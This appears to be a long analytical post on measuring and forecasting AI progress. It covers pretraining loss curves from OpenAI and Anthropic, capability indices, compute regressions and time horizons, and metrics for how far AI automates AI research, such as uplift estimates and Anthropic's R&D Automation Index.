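Microsoft's figure avoids the problem. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its model MAI-2 Base on the same test set and reported a loss of 0.819. The model also uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called the numbers directly comparable and put MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test may still favour OpenAI, because its models could have learned the company's habits and internal names from other parts of the same codebase, even if the snapshot itself stayed out of training. Microsoft's model might do somewhat better by comparison on code from neither company.

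Suleyman regards this access to another company's test set as a special case and suggests using bits per byte and new shared test sets for wider comparisons. Magic, a company that builds coding models, already does something similar. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* compares Magic's base models with other developers' in bits per byte on private code. Magic claims to match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less training compute. Bits per byte make scores comparable across tokenizers, but a developer that selects both its training data and the test code can still have an advantage, so the claim needs an independent test.

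The losses Kaplan published for Anthropic's models on 4 December run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026. These are about a third of OpenAI's losses, but the companies use different data and units, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic's models predict text three times better. Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A change of unit could account for most of the gap, since a loss per byte is about a quarter of the same model's loss per token.

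### Whether the fall of 2026 is real

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, so its slope is much less certain than that of the first. According to 机器之心, METR puts the acceleration at roughly 4 to 10 times.

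The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

A small test set alone can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the losses on individual tokens vary by about 2 nats, and the snapshot is worth only 10,000 independent tokens because code in the same file is similar. The random error in a model's loss would then be about 0.02. The fall from roughly 0.90 for GPT-5.2 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra is about seven times as large. All the models are also tested on the same text, so part of the error cancels when analysts compare them.

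Systematic errors are more plausible. A new tokenizer could produce the whole fall only if its tokens were about 15% shorter, and there is no sign of such a switch. A change in the training data is harder to rule out. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on much more code, especially code organised like its own, they would predict the snapshot better without improving as much on other text. The snapshot may also contain code that earlier OpenAI models wrote, which would be easier to predict for models trained on similar material. OpenAI could test both explanations by also publishing losses on general text, which Pachocki suggests using for comparisons with older models.

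Anthropic's curve is a partial check because it comes from a different company and different data. The loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, about 0.020 a year. It fell by another 0.025 in the seven months to the internal model of November, or 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate.

Even this depends on the unreleased models. Opus 5.5, released in September, had a loss of 0.243. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, the loss fell by only 0.017 a year, slightly slower than before. The two models may differ in size, so the comparison is imperfect. But the chart also plots internal models without the delay between training and release, which makes the end of the curve steeper. If the November model were dated three months later, the loss would have fallen by 0.030 a year since April instead of 0.043.

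A second laboratory's data therefore support a modest acceleration at most. OpenAI could still have accelerated more. Pachocki attributes its acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The research and investment may have produced results within a few months of each other. Without losses measured on a second text, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the sevenfold change would remain.

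### Loss compared with capability

For nearly three years, OpenAI's models improved greatly while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 to 153.8. Even if the change of tokenizer hid a 0.03 improvement in loss, pretraining would explain only part of the 28-point rise.

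The timing suggests that reasoning models and reinforcement learning contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the faster growth of the index since 2024 roughly coincided with both. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested each curve on data left out of the fit. It found that three of the four measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 among non-reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss alone would not have shown this acceleration.

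Kaplan compared individual models, using AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Loss (each company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

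GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimals, which fits Epoch AI's presumption that OpenAI built its o-series on existing base models. The 15.5-point difference in their scores would then come from later training and the extra compute that o1 uses to reason. The three Claude Sonnets, from Anthropic, show the same pattern, gaining 10.5 points with no visible change in loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

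The loss still has some use despite these examples. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model, so a better base seems to help when the later training is similar. But no fixed rate converts loss into index points. From September 2024 to early 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year and the index's frontier rose by 14 points a year, or about 6 points for every 0.01 of loss. At that rate, the faster fall in loss since February 2026 should have added about 100 points a year, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the index. The most likely reason is that most of the earlier gains did not come from pretraining, so the ratio could not predict later ones.

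The two measures agree much better for Anthropic's most recent models. Kaplan's data include both figures for seven of them, from Fable 5 in June 2026 to the internal model of November:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
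| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line through these points has a slope of about 5.6 AECI points per 0.01 of loss, and every model falls within 3 AECI points of it. Loss is still an imperfect guide to the score, since the August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

The good fit could also mislead because Anthropic improved its post-training during the same months, and any two quantities that improve steadily will appear to be related. thezvi raises the same objection to Pachocki's claim that lower loss brought the mathematical results. A fairer test would compare models with different bases but the same post-training. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come close, because Anthropic post-trained both in the same batch. Fable 5.2 has a loss 0.006 lower and a score 2 points higher, which is about 3.3 points for every 0.01 of loss. That is well below the slope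 of the line, as one would expect if better post-training caused part of the apparent effect, but a 2-point difference between two models could also be measurement error.

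## Testing whether inputs predict capability jumps

To test whether an unusually large input leads to an unusually capable model, a laboratory has to check whether the input's departures from its trend line up with capability's departures from trend. A close fit like the one between Anthropic's losses and scores isn't enough to establish this.

### The procedure

1. Choose one input and one output, and keep to a single version of each.
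2. Take the logarithm of the input, because compute grows by multiplication.
3. Date each model by the end of its training where possible, and by its release otherwise.
4. Fit a trend line to each series and subtract it. This leaves each model's residual, its distance above or below trend.
5. Define a jump in advance, for example as a score residual that is at least twice the usual scatter and larger than the score's margin of error.
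6. Compare the input and output residuals of the same model. Then compare input residuals with the output residuals of earlier and later models, to look for a lead or lag.
7. Use the relation to predict models that played no part in the fit.

Switching to a new version of a benchmark can produce what looks like a capability jump. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its original time-horizon tasks and the enlarged suite of January 2026. A tenfold rise in the horizon on the old suite corresponded to a rise of about 16-fold on the new one (95% interval: 10 to 25). An analyst who joined the two series end to end would see an acceleration that came partly from the change of suite.

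The trend should come only from models that finished training before the one under test. If the fit includes the jump, the trend line shifts towards it and the jump looks smaller.

The expected lag depends on the input. Training compute goes into one model, so its effect should appear in that model's own score, though the laboratory knows the compute months before it knows the score. Experiments and research work may not improve scores until a model or two later. If an analyst tries many lags on a short series, one will often look convincing by chance, so a lag found this way needs confirmation on new models.

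### Two rising series

An invented laboratory finishes a model every six months. Its training compute doubles each time and its score on some index rises by 5 points, apart from small deviations:

| Model | Compute (log₁₀ FLOP) | Score | Compute residual | Score residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.1 | 120 | +0.1 | 0 |
| B | 24.1 | 125 | −0.2 | 0 |
| C | 24.7 | 130 | +0.1 | 0 |
| D | 25.0 | 134 | +0.1 | −1 |
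| E | 25.1 | 139 | −0.1 | −1 |
| F | 25.5 | 149 | 0 | +4 |
| G | 25.7 | 149 | −0.1 | −1 |
| H | 26.2 | 154 | +0.1 | −1 |

The correlation between compute and score is 0.98, but compute would correlate about as strongly with the laboratory's headcount or anything else that grows steadily. The correlation between the residuals is exactly zero. Model F is the only jump in the series, and compute would not have predicted it, because model F's compute was on trend and model E's was slightly below.

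The residuals in the table come from trends fitted to all eight models. An analyst with data only for models A to E would have predicted a score of 143.7 for F and measured a jump of 5.3 points instead of 4.

Real capability scores also correlate strongly with release date. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) computes a capability score for 757 models with known release dates and finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between score and date. It rightly adds that almost any competent measure would pass this check. An input therefore deserves attention only if it predicts capability better than the date alone.

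Short series make it hard to establish whether inputs predict capability jumps. With eight models, chance alone produces a residual correlation above 0.75 or below -0.75 about one time in 20, even if successive residuals are independent, which they often aren't. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) relate decades of patents, papers and benchmark results to computing power and the number of researchers. They warn that even several decades of annual data amount to a small sample, because each year's value resembles the last.

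The public sample is even smaller for compute and time horizons. Costa selected 62 AI systems and found both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven. The 35 open models all had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Among the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The gaps aren't random, because they depend on what each company discloses. Seven models are too few to fit a trend, search for a lag and hold some back for testing.

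### What regressions on compute find

Most published work asks an easier question than the one about jumps: how much does capability rise with compute overall? The simplest regression includes the date as well, so that compute doesn't get credit for better methods:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b × years since the first model

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to their stitched benchmark scores and estimated b at 0.37 units a year (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46). Combined with the 20-fold annual efficiency gain from the same fit, this gives a k of about 0.12. On the Epoch Capabilities Index scale, ten times the compute would add about 7 points, and each year would add about 9 points with no additional compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for about a third of the annual gain.

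*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that scaling is the dominant source of progress at the frontier. It regresses benchmark scores on the logarithm of training compute, with separate terms for the period, the developer and the model. For large closed models, its parameter and token counts are estimates from a single website, though the paper includes a version of the analysis without them.

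The disagreement could come from different samples, different corrections for the developer, or the difficulty of separating the effect of compute from that of methods that improved over the same years. If a regression attributes more of the improvement to one and less to the other, its forecast hardly changes for a model that follows both trends, but it can change a lot for a model with unusually high compute, which is the case that matters to someone looking for jumps.

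*One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines how strongly benchmark scores move together. Its leading factor, a single score for what the benchmarks share, tracks release date with an R² of about 0.5. Among the 58 models with known compute, correcting every benchmark for release date cut that factor's share of the common variation by 16.5 percentage points, while correcting for both date and compute cut it by only 9.3. Compute therefore seems to explain little that release date doesn't, although the estimates are noisy. In the main analysis of all models, the interval for the date correction alone runs from −5 to 33 points.

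### Time horizons and a compute slowdown

Comparing models of different sizes from one family gets around the problem, because they share the same methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use such comparisons to support a forecast. Their theory starts from effective compute:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

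Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to compute. They then assume that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

λ is the return to more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experiments and training get constant shares of a laboratory's compute, both grow at the same rate, and the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. Halve one and the other halves too.

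The theory requires γ to be constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with a separate baseline for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope alone explained 91% of the variation around those baselines. Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text regardless of size, which wastes some compute, and correcting for such imbalances raised the figure to 95%. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The evidence is limited because most of the horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, METR measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than usual, and the curve flattens somewhat at the top.

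Applying this to the future is harder to justify. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. Any two series that do so will have a roughly constant ratio between their growth rates, as in the invented example. Growth also never slowed during the period, so the data can't show how time horizons would respond to a slowdown in compute. The family comparisons test how training compute affects a model, but they don't test the claim that fewer experiments would slow the search for better methods.

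If the theory holds, a slowdown in compute growth would delay capability gains by years. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Adding researchers to the model makes the effect only slightly smaller, with halved compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45%. If the model assumes diminishing returns to compute, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

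The dates now look outdated because they extend a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the doubling time since 2024 at roughly three months. The theory also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute, the scenario that worries many people most.

### Bounded and unbounded scales

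A benchmark score stops at 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the same improvement can look completely different on the two kinds of scale. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and the model has to get every one right. If the error rate per step is ε, then:

success on a task of n steps = (1 − ε)ⁿ

50% horizon in steps ≈ 0.69 / ε

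The table follows a model whose error rate halves with each generation:

| Error per step | Success on 10-step tasks | Success on 100-step tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 2% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 277 steps |

An analyst could report a slowdown, a jump or a steady trend from the same five models, depending on the measure. Progress seems to fade on the short tasks, while on the long ones it accelerates and then slows. The horizon doubles with each model, so its growth is steady on a logarithmic scale.

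Researchers therefore usually transform bounded scores before running regressions on them. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For the ten-step tasks, each halving of the error then adds 0.7 to 0.8 to the logit, so the trend is close to a straight line. The logit works less well for the 100-step tasks, where the first halving adds 2.2 and the last adds 0.8. No transformation helps when a score is exactly 0% or 100%.

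The simple model predicts the shape of progress better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues combine it with a published scaling law for loss and find that halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. Doubling the time horizon should then also take about 90 times the compute, but Whitfill and colleagues' estimated slope implies less than five times as much. Errors on tokens probably don't translate directly into failed tasks, because real models can correct their mistakes and later training improves the models in ways that loss doesn't capture.

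Equal steps on a scale may not be equally difficult, even if the scale has no upper limit. Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks showed that a tenfold increase in time horizon can be much harder to reach in one range than in another. A jump is most convincing if it appears on both a capability index and the logarithm of the time horizon.

### Emergent abilities and individual skills

The dispute over "emergent abilities" was largely about how to measure performance. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded, so such abilities seemed impossible to predict from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. A benchmark that accepts only a completely correct answer shows the same pattern as the column for 100-step tasks, where success rises from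 2% to 61% while the error per step falls steadily.

Later work has mostly supported the view that broad measures of capability improve smoothly with compute. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2024 study that fitted S-curves to scores on two large collections of tasks, MMLU and BIG-Bench, as a function of compute. Another study from that year found that the main component shared by many benchmarks correlated with the logarithm of compute. The stitched capability scores of Ho and colleagues also correlate with the logarithm of compute.

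A particular skill is still hard to predict. A model with an error rate of 8% per step would succeed on about one 100-step task in 4,000, so it would probably score zero on a test with 200 tasks, and nobody could tell from that score how far away the skill was. When the model is closer to having the skill, small errors in the forecast matter a lot. If a laboratory expects its next model to have an error rate of 1% and the real figure is 1.5%, the model succeeds on 22% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%. In practice, the laboratory also doesn't know how many steps a real task has, or how often the model will catch its own mistakes.

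Measures of partial progress, such as the number of steps completed or the probability a model gives to the right answer, can improve well before the pass rate does. The jump in the pass rate still matters to users, because a program that works 61% of the time is much more useful than one that works 2% of the time. Input metrics are better suited to forecasting average capability than to predicting when a specific dangerous skill will appear.

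### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after what was probably its largest training run so far. GPT-5 followed in August with a smaller run, according to Epoch AI, because OpenAI had found scaling up post-training more productive. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

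Training compute would have wrongly predicted a jump from GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. GPT-4.5 used more compute but scored 137.2 points in Epoch AI's table, while GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-4.5 never held the record because o1 had reached 142.3 two months earlier. A line that starts at o1-mini's score in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year passes through about 143 at GPT-4.5's release and 149 at GPT-5's, so GPT-4.5 was about six points below the frontier trend and GPT-5 was on it.

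Pretraining still worked for GPT-4.5, though. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated the effect of compute from eight Llama 3 models and concluded that GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as expected. The Llama slope from Ho and colleagues supports this conclusion, since it predicts a gain of about 9 points from ten times the compute, and GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4.

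GPT-4.5 lacked most of the other progress of those two years. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for the most capable models, better methods should have added about 14 more points. Much of that progress probably came from reasoning training, which o1 had but GPT-4.5 didn't. Training compute predicted the difference between two models with similar post-training, but not between models whose post-training differed.

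Development compute would have correctly predicted the direction of change, since OpenAI's spending on research and training was rising throughout. But development compute rises almost every year, so being right about the direction for one pair of models is weak evidence that it predicts capability jumps.

### The acceleration of 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. This was between the two breaks Epoch AI found, a 90% acceleration of its own index in April and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizon in October.

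The index therefore seems to have sped up five months before the supposed cause. This is less of a problem than it looks, because when a series jumps and then keeps climbing, the best fit with two connected lines often puts the bend before the jump. Models are also released some time after the laboratory work on them. However, scores had already begun to pick up before September. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, has 132.3 points, compared with 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February, although the interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro includes the older model's score.

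Training compute did not predict the acceleration in capability. Most leading models after GPT-4 were smaller than it, as tmychow notes, because researchers had found more efficient ways to improve performance. Capability therefore grew faster while the compute used in the best models' final training runs was, if anything, below its earlier trend. The acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which treats compute and the time horizon as growing at constant rates up to 2025. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, a 40% acceleration in one requires a 40% acceleration in the other.

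The inputs that did change were reinforcement learning and the compute that models use while they reason. A laboratory that tracked its reinforcement learning compute separately might have seen the change early. Outsiders can't test this without published figures for that compute over time. Even with those figures, they would have only one capability jump to test against, the one in 2024, and any other input that changed around the same time would fit it equally well.

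### Claude Mythos Preview

With Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic published its own test for a change of pace. It calculated scores on its internal index, AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It then kept only the Claude models that had advanced its own frontier, fitted two straight lines with a break between them, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Depending on the break, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures gives two of the fits:

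| Break at | Before, points per year | After, points per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The higher ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, because no other model in the fit came after Opus 4.6. The residual is a more cautious measure. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 is at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. The old trend would have added 2.6 points in the two months between them, so Mythos Preview was about 5 points above the trend, or four months ahead of it.

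The ratio depends heavily on when the models were announced. An 8-point gain over two months is a rate of 48 points a year, while the same gain over four months is a rate of only 24. If Anthropic had announced the same model in June, the ratio would have been about 1.5 instead of 3 on these readings. Dating both models by the end of training could move the result in either direction.

Anthropic checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also repeated the calculation as of each earlier release to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out, which is a good safeguard against false alarms. Anthropic's greatest remaining doubt was the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. The model's score was also less certain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

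Analysts also disagree about the baseline. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public index and found that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not for the whole field. thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questioned whether the conversion means much. thezvi prefers to compare Claude with Claude, because earlier Claude models had the same relative weaknesses on the index. Both comparisons can be right, because a laboratory that catches up with its rivals jumps relative to its own past without moving the frontier much. Anthropic's own trend is the relevant baseline for testing Anthropic's inputs.

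The kind of capability also matters. On Epoch AI's separate index of about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, Mythos Preview stood out as a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build the attack, so moderate gains at each stage could produce a large jump in complete attacks, as in the example of 100-step tasks.

Whether the jump followed an unusually large training run is harder to say, because Anthropic has not published the model's compute. The available clues are indirect:

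- Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that later models would be much bigger.
- Greenblatt guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's total supply of compute. Forecasting AI Futures considers this roughly on trend for the industry but possibly above trend for Anthropic.
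- Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, infers from a price about five times higher that the model is about five times larger. He considers an unusual increase in compute one of the two most plausible explanations, along with chance or catching up.
- Anthropic's Sam McCandlish spoke only of "most" of the year's Claude models when he put their compute below 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that this leaves room for Mythos Preview to have used more.

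If Opus 4.6 used just under 10²⁶ FLOP and Mythos Preview used 10²⁷, compute rose about tenfold in two months, far above any trend. On the Llama slope, that increase corresponds to about 9 points, enough to explain the whole 8-point gain. If Mythos Preview used only twice as much compute as Opus 4.6, compute explains about 3 of the 8 points. These figures treat AECI points as equal to ECI points, which is only roughly true.

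Anthropic attributes the identifiable gains to human research and withholds the details. Compute may still have contributed, since the research may have made a larger model worth training, and thezvi suspects something similar. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's more general view that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect because many recent gains came from algorithms. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's longer acceleration since October 2025, but its conclusion covers many models and may not hold for this one.

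The next models left it unclear whether the faster pace would last. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, according to Forecasting AI Futures, but it scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't count towards the frontier. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5's ability to do AI research as "on the expected trendline of improvement". Both results are consistent with either a one-off increase in model size or a lasting change of pace that began with the largest models. Knowing the training compute of Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 would help to distinguish between these explanations, and Anthropic could publish all three figures without revealing anything about its methods.

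## Research done by AI as an input, and METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, an input that FLOP counts don't include. Laboratories could once roughly measure this input by counting their researchers. AI agents now write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs, so a laboratory can do far more research with the same number of people.

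### Why headcount no longer measures research labour

Research labour now has two parts:

effective research labour = researchers × uplift

Uplift is the ratio of what a researcher gets done with AI to what they get done without it. If the uplift of 500 researchers rises from 1.2 to 2, their effective labour rises from 600 to 1,000 with no change in headcount. Like algorithmic efficiency in the formula for effective compute, uplift cannot be observed directly.

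A laboratory can at least record how much its researchers use AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher's use of coding agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. At the 90th percentile, usage reached $23,000 a day. These figures are weak evidence of results, because an agent that fails at a task ten times uses more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try.

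OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, the uplift is about 1.7.

Even a correct uplift isn't the factor by which research speeds up, since experiments also need chips. A common way to combine the two is:

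research output = (effective research labour)ᵃ × (experimental compute)¹⁻ᵃ

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with compute. The table shows the growth in research output if experimental compute stays the same:

| Uplift | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| 4 | 1.5× | 2.0× | 2.6× |
| 12 | 2.1× | 3.5× | 5.7× |

People also mean different things by uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines an uplift of four as Anthropic being indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but got four hours of working time for every hour that passed. The extra hours would help with meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the essay, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to have been that useful.

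### Proposed metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics to track how much AI research AI carries out, and how this affects progress and human oversight. They point out that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering, although research also involves choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. Several of their metrics bear directly on research as an input:

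| Metric | What it would track |
|---|---|
| AI R&D evaluations | Whether AI can do research tasks under test conditions |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | The measured difference AI makes |
| Staff surveys | The difference researchers think AI makes |
| Researcher time allocation | Which activities still take people's time |
| Researcher headcount | The number of people doing research |
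| Compute distribution | What the laboratory uses its chips for |
| Capital share of R&D spending | How far spending shifts from people to capital such as chips |

None of these metrics is enough alone. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on compute has a capital share of 80%. Another $1 billion of compute raises it to 83%, whether the new chips run AI agents or allow larger experiments. Compute distribution would distinguish the two cases, which is why Chan and colleagues want laboratories to use the metrics together.

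Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute distribution and capital share relatively easy for companies to track. Time allocation takes more work, and randomised trials take much more. For sensitive figures such as capital share, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals.

Little of this is public at present. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all the empirical data come from what companies choose to release.

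### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic released one such measure, the R&D Automation Index, on 17 September 2026, along with its snapshot of compute. The company samples its research work and has Claude rate each piece from AL0 to AL5, with higher levels meaning more automation. At AL4, Claude leads the work under human supervision. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

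The share of work at or above a fixed level can rise steeply even if automation advances at a steady rate. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 levels. With an average of 2.0, only 0.6% of the work reaches level 4. With an average of 3.5 the share is 27%, and at 4.0 it is 50%, so the last half level adds almost as much as the previous one and a half. Publishing the share at every level would show whether the whole distribution is moving or only the part near AL4.

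The index also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the work that Claude led used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, people can complete the remaining 74% about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from help with the work that people still lead. The share of time may also be smaller than 26%, depending on how Anthropic weights the sample. If 26 of 100 pieces of work would each take a person a day, and the other 74 a five-day week each, the 26 account for only about 7% of the working time.

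Having Claude rate its own contribution is an obvious weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges. The low figure for February suggests that Claude doesn't give high ratings freely, since it can't have wrongly given them to more than one piece in a hundred. But February's work may have contained few borderline cases, while August's probably contained many. Anthropic could check this by having people rate part of both samples without knowing the dates, and by using the same version of Claude to rate both months.

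In OpenAI's task data, agents do much better at some research work than others. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. If success at each were independent, agents would complete a project that needed all three without help only about 7% of the time. Humans therefore remain central to research at OpenAI.

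### Eight times as much code

Code volume is much easier to count. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research using several standard economic models, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. All of the models gave an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa did.

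One common economic model shows how such a calculation works. It assumes that researchers continue to spend the same share of their time on coding:

uplift = (growth in code)ᶜ

Here c is the share of time spent coding. If it is one half, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2.8. The result also depends on how well additional code can substitute for other research work, such as careful thought about which experiment to run:

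| Time spent coding before AI | Code is a poor substitute | The formula above | Code is a perfect substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| One third | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| One half | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The first column of results uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In most cases the share of time spent coding matters more than this elasticity, but neither can be inferred from the volume of code. If coding was only a fifth of the work, the uplift stays well below Kwa's threshold of two.

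The assumption about quality is at least as important. If agents need twice as many lines for the same function, useful code has grown fourfold, and the uplift for a researcher who spent a third of the time coding falls from 2.0 to 1.6. When code takes less effort to write, people also tend to write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Those programs may be useful but are probably worth less than the earlier ones.

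### Asking researchers

Researchers can ask people about uplift directly, though the answers depend on the question. METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work and got a median answer of three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. The difference makes sense if people use agents for many minor tasks. When the question was worded the same way for each date, respondents estimated that AI tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of all these gains.

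Anthropic also used staff surveys in its February 2026 risk report. In its review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also objected that the report overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all the research itself.

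### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

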